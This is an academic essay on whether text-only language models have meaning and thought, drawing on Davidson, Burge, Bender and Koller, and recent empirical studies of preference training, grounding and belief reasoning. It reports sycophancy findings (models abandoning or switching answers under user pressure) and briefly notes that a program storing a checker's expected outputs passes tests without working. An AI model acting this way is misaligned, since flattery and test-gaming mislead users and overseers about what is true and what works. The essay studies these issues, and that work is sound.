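Lederman and Mahowald show how text produced by a machine with no mind can still have meaning. They call meaning *basic* when it belongs to an inscription made directly by something with beliefs, desires and intentions, and *derivative* when it comes from such an inscription. Suppose a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though nobody intended to make the copy.

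Language models can produce new sentences as well as copy existing ones, so Lederman and Mahowald need to explain how a new sentence can have derivative meaning. They start with a program that picks single words at random from human texts. Each word it produces refers to whatever the original word referred to. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is meaningless because the words came together by accident. They contrast this with a program that takes an existing sentence and replaces the names in it with other names. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

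A language model preserves what Lederman and Mahowald call intelligibility. When trained on text that people can understand, it mostly produces understandable text, and if trained on gibberish, it would very probably produce gibberish. It is therefore no accident that its new sentences are intelligible, and they can derive their meaning from the training text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the model is sensitive only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but whose words mean very different things. If its texts had the same patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same sentences. The example changes what the texts mean, but people in that community would still understand them, so it doesn't show that models are insensitive to whether texts are intelligible.

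Newly coined names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person and describe them truthfully under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody in the training text used it for him, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have inherited this use.

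One could say that the surrounding description fixes the reference, since its words are ordinary and have long histories. Lederman and Mahowald's other example is harder to explain this way. They suppose that a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it, and then talks about them by name. Nobody can have written about the picture before the model made it. They expected that models could do this but did not test it systematically.

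They consider whether human intentions might supply the missing reference. They allow that human raters' preferences might do so, but expect that a model without preference training could also do the task well enough. The user who asks for an invented name may intend it to refer to whoever fits the description, but a randomly generated prompt with the same words would presumably get an equally meaningful reply. They find it more promising that readers supply the meaning by understanding the text, though readers can understand a sentence the wind happened to form in sand just as well.

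Lederman and Mahowald think it would be simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They treat such cases as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, for anyone who thinks that having beliefs and intentions may just mean behaving in ways that such states explain well. This evidence comes from what the model can do, not from the fact that it inherited its words from human text.

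The photocopier is a serious problem for the inheritance argument if that argument is about minds. The words on a photocopied page inherit their reference from someone earlier in the chain who triangulated, but nobody thinks the photocopier therefore has beliefs about Shakespeare. So inheriting a word's reference can't be enough for thought, or even for triangulation. Luke acquires a belief as well as a name when he reads about Peano, but he already had many other beliefs.

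### Davidson as an awkward ally

Davidson denied that shared practices are what make speech meaningful. This counts against one way of closing the gap between reference and thought, which is to argue that a model joins the practice of the people who use words rather than merely copying the words. On this argument, if belonging to a practice gives words their meaning, it might also provide the social setting that Davidson requires for thought.

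In "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986), Davidson discusses Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Her listeners can work out what she means even though no convention connects "epitaphs" with epithets. According to Davidson, a listener starts a conversation with expectations about what the speaker's words will mean, which he calls a prior theory, and adjusts them as the speaker talks. The result is a passing theory, which may fit only this speaker on this occasion. Communication succeeds when the listener arrives at the passing theory the speaker intended. Since nobody can have learned this theory in advance, Davidson concluded that "there is no such thing as a language", at least of the kind many philosophers and linguists had supposed.

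The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected to Davidson's view that speakers don't need to share a practice. Dummett thought of a language as a practice that exists independently of any particular speaker. Anyone who argues that a model gets the social setting for thought by joining a practice must think of language in roughly the same way. Lepore and Ludwig, who examine two rounds of the exchange, report that many readers find it unclear whether Dummett and Davidson seriously disagreed in the end. But Davidson restated his view in "The Social Aspect of Language" (1994). He agreed that language is social, but thought it essential only that a speaker intends an interpreter to understand her in a certain way, and that the interpreter does. Two people who each spoke a different language could meet this condition if they understood each other.

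On Davidson's view, using words as a community uses them is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning something by them. His example of a mouse trained to say "cheese" shows that it isn't sufficient. He would agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye, against Koch, that meaning something requires intentions, though he cares less about conventions than they do. A model can usually work out what Mrs Malaprop meant, and this ability looks closer to what Davidson had in mind than the model's conformity to ordinary usage does. But it is an ability to interpret a speaker, and the model would have to exercise it in a conversation.

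Tyler Burge gives the community the role that Davidson denies it. In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), he imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the man is wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for ailments like the one in his thigh. His words there would express a different belief, which could be true. Only the community's use of the word differs between the two cases, so the community helps to determine what he believes.

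Davidson denied that we must give a person's words the meanings their community gives them. On his view, the doctor should ask what this patient means by "arthritis", given everything else the patient says. Burge's view is more favourable to a model, because it allows someone to have beliefs about arthritis while understanding the word imperfectly. But Burge's patient already has beliefs about his body and is willing to accept the doctor's correction. Burge argues that the community affects the content of a thinker's beliefs, but it doesn't follow that a system becomes a thinker by learning from what a community has written.

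A different essay by Davidson better supports the claim about words. Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, draws on Davidson's argument that we can't make sense of a language whose speakers live in a conceptual world wholly cut off from ours. Denson concludes that a model's words are about the one world we all share. We can notice a model's mistake about an object only because we take most of its output to be about the same things we talk about. But Denson also thinks that training transforms the text so thoroughly that the model's output has little connection to the writers' beliefs. On this account, we interpret the output without supposing that the model believes it, which Davidson's radical interpreter can't do because she works out meaning and belief together.

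### Colour words without sight

People blind from birth use colour words, and one who says that strawberries are red has said something true. Like Luke, she depends on other people for what "red" refers to. Unlike Luke's single sentence, her use of colour words also shows how much someone can understand through language.

In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to name yellow as the colour of a banana. But the two groups reasoned about colour similarly. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Conversation seems to have given the blind participants a good understanding of how colour works, even where it had not taught them a particular thing's colour.

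This supports the inheritance argument against the view that every word needs its own direct contact with the world. But a blind speaker has handled bananas, ridden in cars and talked about both with people who could correct her. Her colour words draw on many other words that she learned in the presence of things she could touch or hear. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman describe a blind child, Kelli, who raised her hands when someone asked her to look up. Blindfolded sighted children of about her age turned their faces upwards. Kelli had given "look" a meaning based on touch, and both she and the adults could check it.

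Someone who learns words this way can start with very few. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, and her teacher, Anne Sullivan, later taught her words by spelling them into her hand. In Keller's account, she understood what Sullivan was doing when Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller could perceive both the water and the word only by touch, but she and Sullivan were still responding to the same water and to each other.

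These cases fit what Davidson said about guanacos, since each person had already learned some words in the presence of things. A text-only model would have to learn all of its words from other words. Defenders of inheritance can answer that the writers had the necessary contact with things, so the model doesn't need its own. This is a reasonable answer about reference, and it also applies to the words on the photocopied page, but Davidson's history requirement applies to the thinker itself.

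Mandelkern and Linzen end with an imaginary person, Izzy, who has no such stock of words. He has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends out messages from his brain. He gradually learns to use the screen competently and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that he has joined our linguistic community and is referring to Peano.

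We may be inclined to credit Izzy with thoughts because he has a human brain and presumably wants to get out. Unlike a model in training, he also has people who read his messages and can answer them. Suppose the screen had shown him only text that people wrote for one another. The names in it would have the same histories as before, but nobody would ever have responded to anything he said.

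## Do human ratings and live conversation give a model a second person?

Real language models get reactions from people, which Izzy's one-way screen leaves out. Human raters judge a model's answers during preference training, and users reply to it once it is in use. A rater or user would be a second person in Davidson's sense, someone whom the model addresses and responds to, only if the model and the person responded to each other's responses to the same thing. Their exchanges would also have to give the model a grasp of error, which Davidson thought only communication could provide.

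### How preference training works

Suppose a user writes that there is a large animal with a long mane in the next field, and asks if it is a cow. Preference training could use this question as follows:

1. The model produces two answers. Answer *a* is that the animal is probably a horse, since cows don't have manes. Answer *b* is that it does sound like a cow.
2. A rater reads the question and both answers, and chooses *a*.
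3. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a number, its reward.
4. The language model answers more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure shifts the language model's weights towards answers that score highly.

The reward model's numbers are tied to the raters' choices by this formula:

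P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(r(*a*) − r(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(*a*) − r(*b*))))

Here r(*a*) and r(*b*) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If *a* has a reward of 2 and *b* a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will prefer *a*. Equal rewards give 0.5. Training minimizes the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) (Arai and Tsugawa 2024, *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*). With rewards of 2 and 1, this expression is 0.31 if the rater chose *a* and 1.31 if she chose *b*, so the reward model's weights shift more when it predicted her choice badly.

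The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability as 2 and 1, so no particular reward means that an answer is true. A rater who thinks both answers are false may still have to pick one, and her choice enters the formula like any other.

In step 4, developers also subtract a penalty if the model's answers drift too far from what it would have produced before. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs of answers. With either method, the rater has usually left by the time the weights change. A reward model also scores many answers that nobody reads.

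### The parent and the rater

When the child at the fence says "cow" and the parent says "no, that's a horse", the horse prompts both remarks. The rater sees only sentences, and she chooses *a* because she knows something about manes. Horses therefore affect the model's weights through her past experience, but the particular animal the user asked about affects her choice only through his description of it.

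The child can also answer back, for instance by objecting that this one is brown too. The rater never finds out what the model does with her choice, and the model's next answer may go to another rater or to the reward model. Raters and the model influence each other, but that doesn't require any discussion between them, just as customers can change a restaurant's menu by what they order without ever discussing a dish with the cook.

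Preference training reinforces only approval. Davidson's child learning "table" relies on its teacher's approval too, but the child also has the table in front of it, so it can connect the approval with something other than the teacher's mood.

Arai and Tsugawa draw a stronger conclusion about text-only models. They find only three points at which such a model might be connected to the world: its training text, its preference training and its conversations. People can change what the model receives at all three. If somebody replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to treat the new sentence as true. They therefore argue that text-only models are open to truths about the world only through the people who supply the text and the ratings.

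Parents can mislead a child as well. But if they used "rainbow-coloured" for every red thing the child saw, the child would probably end up with an unusual word for red, and an interpreter could discover this by watching what the child used it for. An interpreter of a text-only model can't watch it apply words to things they both perceive, and could only compare its sentences with other sentences.

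Arai and Tsugawa argue that the exchange between people and a model establishes what is correct or incorrect for the model, with a low rating working as a sanction. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning by the inferences that speakers treat as correct. They even extend their account to training in which one model rates another's answers without people present.

The view that approval is all there is to being correct is hard to combine with Davidson's argument from error. On that view, an answer that everyone approves of can't be wrong, so approval can't teach anyone the difference between being approved and being correct. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that Brandom himself insists on distinguishing what people do from what they ought to do. A better version of their view would say that raters are themselves trying to get things right about the world. But then the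 raters supply the grasp of error, and we would still have to ask whether the model acquires it from them.

### When the user says "Are you sure?"

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Preference training will reinforce it if raters prefer answers that agree with them, because the reward model learns to predict the raters' choices, whatever their reasons. One way to test for it is to challenge a model's answer and see whether its response depends on whether the answer was wrong.

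Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, questioned the answers of five models released in 2024 and 2025. They used 2,511 mathematical word problems that have an answer and 2,600 that lack information needed to solve them. After each reply, they tried three follow-ups in separate conversations: "Are you sure?", a question asking whether the model was sure of its particular answer, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it wasn't the right answer to any of the problems.

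GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Phi-4 kept at least 97 per cent of their right answers to the solvable problems after every follow-up. A DeepSeek model kept only 57 per cent when asked "Are you sure?" But GPT-4o and Phi-4 also kept more than 70 per cent of their wrong answers and corrected only about 5 to 10 per cent. The DeepSeek model corrected 62 to 70 per cent of its wrong answers to solvable problems.

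Mistral 7B, the weakest of the five models at the solvable problems, showed the clearest sign of sycophancy. When it got one of these problems wrong and the follow-up asked about its particular answer, it corrected itself 62 per cent of the time. When the follow-up suggested 36, it switched to a different wrong answer 79 per cent of the time. The problem was in its context in both cases, and only the user's wording had changed.

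Lachenmaier and colleagues didn't compare models with and without preference training, so these results don't show that it is the cause. The DeepSeek model changed wrong answers considerably more often than right ones, as one would expect if a challenge led it to work through the problem again. So the results also don't show that models respond to challenges regardless of whether they were right. But neither keeping an answer nor changing it is, on its own, evidence of a grasp of error. Someone who understood that he might be wrong would treat "Are you sure?" as a reason to look at the problem again, and his answer would then depend on the problem.

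### When a program does the correcting

Developers can also train a model with rewards that no rater chooses. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts names alphabetically. A checker runs the program on twenty lists, and the reward is 1 if every list comes out in order and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, a program can check whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones.

Such a reward doesn't depend on whether anybody likes the answer. A faulty sorting program fails its tests even if the model's description of it would have convinced every rater. Arai and Tsugawa's claim therefore needs a qualification. People write the tests, but they don't decide whether a given program passes them, so here a model's weights respond to something other than human opinion.

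A program that stored the right results for the checker's twenty lists would pass every test without being able to sort anything else. And there are no such tests for most of what people talk about, including whether the animal in the next field is a cow.

For Davidson, the greater difficulty would be that nobody is doing the correcting. The checker doesn't take the program to be correct or incorrect, and nobody can disagree with it. The checker's designers did the thinking, as the designers of the heat-seeking missile did.

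Ludwig's lone walker, who finds a withered tree where he thought he had seen a man, also corrects himself without anyone's help. If Ludwig is right that this is an occasion for using the concept of belief, then a model's failing a test might be one too. It wouldn't follow that the model uses the concept. A model whose weights have shifted after a failed test may respond differently next time, but so may a dog that hears the bell and gets no food. A checker can detect errors without relying on anyone's approval, but Davidson wanted the creature to understand them as errors.

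### Can something respond if its weights stay fixed?

In conversation, a particular person writes to the model. The model's weights stay fixed, but its next reply can depend on what that person has just written.

In a live conversation, the model's last reply prompts the user's remark, and the model's next reply depends on that remark. A sceptic may object that the model is only continuing a document. If a developer wrote both sides of the conversation in advance and supplied them as the context, the model would give its next token exactly the same probabilities, so the user's presence seems to make no difference. But a person with a false memory of a conversation might also carry on just as he would after a real one, and we don't conclude from this that people never respond to each other.

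A response also doesn't have to leave a lasting trace. A man with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes, but he was responding while it went on. Davidson's own account of communication relies heavily on such temporary adjustments, since a listener's passing theory may fit only one speaker on one occasion. The fixed weights matter more for the history requirement, because a model can take part in millions of conversations without any of them becoming part of its history.

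Conversation includes mutual response in a minimal sense. Whether it includes more depends on what a model does when it and the user may have misunderstood each other.

### Asking what the other person means

People in conversation keep checking that they understand each other well enough for their purposes, for example by asking questions. Researchers call this grounding. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an earlier finding that language models do this far less than people and tend to carry on as if they and the user already understood each other. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a problem this can cause. When a request leaves something out, models often settle on a wrong reading early and struggle to recover from it. The paper also cites evidence that deleting all of a model's earlier replies from the context sometimes doesn't make the conversation worse. That would be strange between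 two people, because much of what each says responds to how the other understood the last remark.

In Lachenmaier and colleagues' study, the models avoided giving a number for only 18 to 45 per cent of the problems with missing information. When a model wrongly gave a number, it often also mentioned that something was amiss, from 42 per cent of cases (Phi-4) to 70 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5). These percentages are rough, because they come from a simple automatic classifier that was right about three-quarters of the time. Even so, a model can evidently produce a sentence about the gap in a question and then answer as if there were none.

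Counting clarification questions isn't a reliable way to compare models with people, though. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied a building task in which one person instructs another. When an instruction contained an ambiguous phrase such as "the previous one", the human builders rarely asked what it meant, and usually acted first and sorted out any confusion later. A language model given the same dialogue sometimes asked straight away. People can leave a question unasked because they expect to notice a mistake and correct it.

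What happens after a mistake may therefore be more informative. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people and an AI system worked together over chat. In some trials they had no shared view of the task, and they made fewer clarifications and corrections, although the researchers had expected more to make up for it. The number fell further as the trials went on. The AI often failed to clarify what it meant even when asked, which may be why people stopped asking.

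Users' sense of having a partner is weak evidence that they have one. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall that people attributed understanding and empathy to ELIZA, an early chatbot, because of fairly superficial features of its wording. They point out that such reactions may come from users' habits of interpretation and not from the system's abilities. A model's clarifying questions might strengthen users' sense of having a partner. *Is That Clear?* raises the possibility that users who have answered such questions will feel better understood and so check the model's answer less carefully.

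### Settling on a short name

Two people who keep referring to the same things soon agree on short names for them, as 163 pairs did with abstract shapes in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025). This comes close to what Verheggen thinks triangulation requires, since they work out together what their words apply to.

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) introduces a version of the task without pictures. A speaker and a listener have the same list of four everyday items. The speaker has to get the listener to pick one of them without using any part of its name. For "dustpan", the speaker might begin with a long description, such as "a flat thing with a handle that you sweep dirt into". Each item comes up six times, for a total of 24 turns, and both players learn after each turn whether the listener chose correctly.

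Hua and colleagues first collected 200 games with human speakers. They excluded about a third of the speakers, who seemed to think they were supposed to vary their descriptions. The others behaved as people do with pictures. Their messages got shorter and kept to the same words, and the listener chose correctly more often. Well-known commercial and open models of the time didn't develop short, stable names.

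The researchers then trained some of the open models to shorten repeated references. From 2,000 television scripts, they extracted passages in which a character mentions something again in fewer words. They used the shorter phrase as the preferred continuation and the original longer phrase as the rejected one. After this training, the models shortened their messages by up to 26 per cent over a game, and the listener's accuracy rose.

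The method is a form of preference training, but no rater chose between the answers, and nobody had to understand the model while it was learning. The models learned from records of human conversations that later mentions of the same thing are usually shorter. A human speaker may shorten a description because the listener has just shown he understood it. We could test whether a speaker is responding to the listener or following the learned pattern by having the listener misunderstand a short name. A speaker who is responding to the listener should then go back to a longer description, while one who is following the pattern might not.

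The speakers in the human games settled on short names with their listener, not knowing it was GPT-4o. So a model can act as the listener well enough for a person to form a naming habit with it, even if models were poor at forming such habits themselves.

### What someone believes and what is so

Grasping error requires distinguishing what someone believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. In one test, the user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even if X is false.

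They published a larger study in 2025, with 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. But when the belief was somebody else's ("Mary believes that…"), their accuracy was only 1.6 per cent lower for false beliefs than for true ones. If the models couldn't separate belief from fact, they should have had trouble with other people's false beliefs too.

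Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, suggest that this happens because models often answer whether the claim is true instead of the question they were asked. They put the same kind of question to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 18 different expressions of belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, and with "I seriously doubt", it was reversed. For "believe" and three similar expressions, average accuracy on false claims was 48.3 per cent. It rose to 80.7 per cent when Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check the facts, and fell to 37.2 per cent when they told them to check.

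So most of these failures come from misreading the task. The misreading is understandable, since people seldom state a belief and then ask whether they hold it. A listener might well take the question as a request to be corrected.

In more natural tests, a model has to keep track of what different people know. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reruns a test from 2023 in which people join and leave a conversation and miss some of what the others say. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about the participants' beliefs correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 in the rerun, while people scored 87.5. The rerun used a sample of 174 sets of questions, and another language model graded the answers. At least one official answer is also debatable, because a speaker has apparently mistaken one woman for another and only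 the model's "wrong" answer reflects this.

Some evidence suggests that training after the prediction stage helps models reason about false beliefs. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) tested two families of models at different points in their training, using stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate. The later training, which included direct preference optimization, brought the largest improvement in the condition that best tests reasoning about false beliefs. But it also included practice on example answers, so correction may not have caused the improvement. The ability was also fragile, since using a word like "thinks" in the story made models more likely to attribute a false belief, even to a character whose belief was true.

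Models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about these tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models sometimes write, while working on an answer, that the question is a classic false belief test. They may then be applying what they have learned about the test instead of working out what the character believes.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tried to separate these two possibilities with a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it can rain without my knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. Twelve models mostly recognised that such sentences are odd, but they were much more willing to accept one if the speaker was reading its first half aloud from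 a worksheet. Their acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when they could reason in writing first, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence in the same setting.

Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what they would assert in various situations, and separately what situation a speaker might be in if she uttered a given sentence. The two sets of answers didn't match. For a speaker who has evidence of rain but believes it isn't raining, the models chose only "It isn't raining". But when given Moore's sentence, they said the same speaker could have uttered it. The models' written reasoning often cited Moore or a rule about the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

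People might also be bad at matching what they would say with what they would infer from others, so the mismatch alone doesn't set models apart. But the result fits the rest of the evidence. Models can distinguish what is true from what a character believes, and the better ones do this quite reliably in simple cases. It is less clear that they apply the distinction to themselves, as Davidson says a believer must.

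### Surprisal is not surprise

What researchers call a language model's surprisal may not be the surprise that Davidson considered necessary for thought. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 after "The cat is on the", and "piano" 0.001, then "mat" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "piano" about 10 bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, the loss that training reduces is the sum of the surprisals of the tokens in the training text.

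High surprisal doesn't require a mistake. Someone who knows that a die is fair gives a six a probability of one in six, so a six has a surprisal of about 2.6 bits, but it doesn't contradict anything he believed. Likewise, "piano" may be an unlikely word in a true sentence, and "mat" a likely word in a false one. Surprisal measures how well a model predicted the text, not whether the text is true.

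Davidson's example of the missing coin depends on a contrast between an old belief and a new one, and calculating surprisal involves no such contrast. During training, high surprisal changes the weights, and the old weights are gone. At most, this resembles the person in Davidson's example who loses the belief about the coin without being surprised.

A model might still register such a contrast in some other way. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested something close to this with a text-based game played by 28 models and ten people. The player reads about being in a room with other characters while people move objects between containers. In one kind of scenario, the player leaves while others stay, and then has to name what is in a certain container. The contents may have changed since the player left, so the player should give up half a point to ask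 their teammate. A player who was still in the room when the last object went in should answer without asking.

When the most recent models had to choose at once, they did as well as people at recognising that a teammate had out-of-date information, but none did notably better than chance at recognising this about themselves. Several of the newer models matched the human players when they could reason in writing first. People also work things out on paper, so the need to write doesn't count against a model. But the model was never in the room, and the out-of-date information it had to recognise belonged to a character the game called "you".

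## What do a text-only model and its user respond to in common?

A text-only model was not in the room in Ackerman's game and has never been in a field with a cow. Suppose a user standing at a fence types, "There's a cow staring at me. What does it want?" The model replies, "The cow is probably just curious." The cow prompted the user's message, but only the message reached the model. Davidson located the cause of a thought where the lines from two creatures meet. In this case, one line runs from the user to the cow and the other from the model to the message. If they don't meet at the cow, the user and the model have no common cause. A longer conversation wouldn't help, because the model would still be responding to messages while the user responded to the cow.

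Goldstein and Levinstein try to answer a more general challenge about how a system whose only input is strings of text could understand prompts about the outside world. A good answer might still not satisfy Davidson, because he requires the model to respond to the cow together with somebody else, which takes more than some connection with cows.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Much of the debate about text-only models goes back to a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at detecting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

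As long as A just chats about her day, the octopus does well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that in response to similarly worded messages. A may be happy with this, but Bender and Koller think she supplies all of the reply's meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, and the octopus has no idea what she is talking about.

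Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. These intents are about things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. To understand e is to recover i. The octopus in their thought experiment receives any number of expressions but nothing that would let it check a guess about the intents, so they think it could listen forever without learning what the messages mean.

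Bender and Koller also cite research on children that closely resembles Davidson's triangle. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months didn't pick up a new word from a speaker behind a screen, but did from someone attending to the same thing as they were. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Bender and Koller conclude that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from text alone either. These findings are good evidence about children but weak evidence about machines. Language models have learned from text to write fluent German, so whatever held the Dutch children back doesn't hold the models back in the same way.

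### What happened to the bear?

Bender and Koller put GPT-2, a 2019 model, in the octopus's place. They asked it what to do about a bear when they had only some sticks, and its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" A more elaborate prompt produced advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times. It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

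Current chatbots can add three and five, and Millière and Buckner reported in 2024 that models could solve many difficult mathematical problems. Models also improved at everyday reasoning. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) describes testing a newer version of GPT-3 on 80 prompts from 2020. The newer version was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject. The paper doesn't include the bear example among the improvements it describes, but a chatbot today would very likely have something sensible to say about a bear.

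Bender and Koller define a "pure LM" as a system trained only to predict strings, so they could reply that a chatbot isn't one, because it also gets preference training. They also admit that published computer code often includes tests, which pair a program's inputs with the right outputs, and that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. So the success of today's chatbots doesn't prove that predicting text was enough.

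But their reason for expecting the octopus to fail was poor, because a system can generalise as well as memorise. They thought that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people keep coming up with new things to say. Millière and Buckner argue that models can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs, as well as repeat parts of it.

Success at a task also doesn't settle whether the task requires understanding. Bender and Koller discuss translation models that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. They write that if these models became as accurate as models trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their view, but they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. One could likewise say that giving advice on bears might not require it.

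*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) tells a version of the story in which the islanders may never find out about the octopus. Its messages make sense to people in every situation, yet they have no meaning of their own because the octopus can't assign them any. This version doesn't predict any mistakes by the octopus, so no later model could refute it. But the bear then provides no evidence either, and we have only our intuition about the octopus. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells the story of the bear and reports that the field "remains deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write.

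The answer to Davidson's question depends on what caused the octopus's reply, and whether the same thing caused A's message. The quality of the advice doesn't matter, because the octopus would never have seen the bear even if its advice saved A's life.

### Where does the model's "cow" come from?

When the model tells the user at the fence that the cow is probably just curious, its word "cow" has two sets of causes, one going back through the conversation and the other through training. The table starts with the causes nearest to the model.

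| Steps back from the model's "cow" | Through the conversation | Through training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tokens of the user's message | The model's weights |
| 2 | The user's keystrokes | The tokens of the training text |
| 3 | The user's belief that a cow is staring at him | The writers' keystrokes |
| 4 | The light that reaches the user's eyes | The writers' beliefs about cows |
| 5 | The cow at the fence | Cows that the writers, or people they learned from, had met |

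The cow at the fence helps cause the model's reply, since without it the user would have typed something else. So a line of sorts connects the model with the cow, but it goes through the user, which is a problem for triangulation.

With the parent and child, we could rule out the child's retina because it didn't affect the parent. We can't do the same with the user's retina, because the cow affects the model only through the user, whereas it affected the parent and child separately. The light in the user's eyes and his belief about the cow help cause his message, and through it the model's reply. If a thought is about the nearest cause that two responses share, as Davidson once suggested, then the user and the model would be talking about something in the user's head.

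If a child mistakes a horse for another animal, a parent who is there can look at it and correct the child. A text-only model can detect a user's mistake only if the user's own description reveals it.

But people also learn about things through other people. A doctor on the telephone knows about a patient's rash only from his description, so if he describes it wrongly, she will be wrong too. She clearly has thoughts about the rash, but she has also examined other rashes alongside other people. A text-only model relies on descriptions in every conversation and has never examined the things described, or others like them, alongside anyone.

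The causes in the training column don't go through the user, so they could give the model its own connection to cows, though to cows in general rather than to the one at the fence. That needn't be a problem, because the parent and the child had also met different cows in the past. But people often use a word when the thing isn't nearby, and the training text includes fictional cows, such as the one that jumped over the moon. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that we talk about absent, past, future, possible and fictional things, and that this makes it hard to get from the occurrence of a word to the thing it stands for.

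What people write about a thing also depends on what they think is worth mentioning. Bender and Koller give the example of four-legged dogs. Most dogs have four legs, so a writer has little reason to mention it, but is likely to comment on a dog with three.

### Maps inside the model

One answer to the objection is that a model doesn't need to see places or objects if it has built an accurate picture of them from text. Researchers look for such pictures with a probe, a small separate program that they train to predict a property, such as a city's location, from the model's internal activity.

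Williams describes several findings of this sort. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models trained on text. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity, and the pattern of similarities had a modest but statistically significant match with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a probe could estimate the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activity. When a prompt mentioned an event, the activity in one direction fell between the values for earlier and later events.

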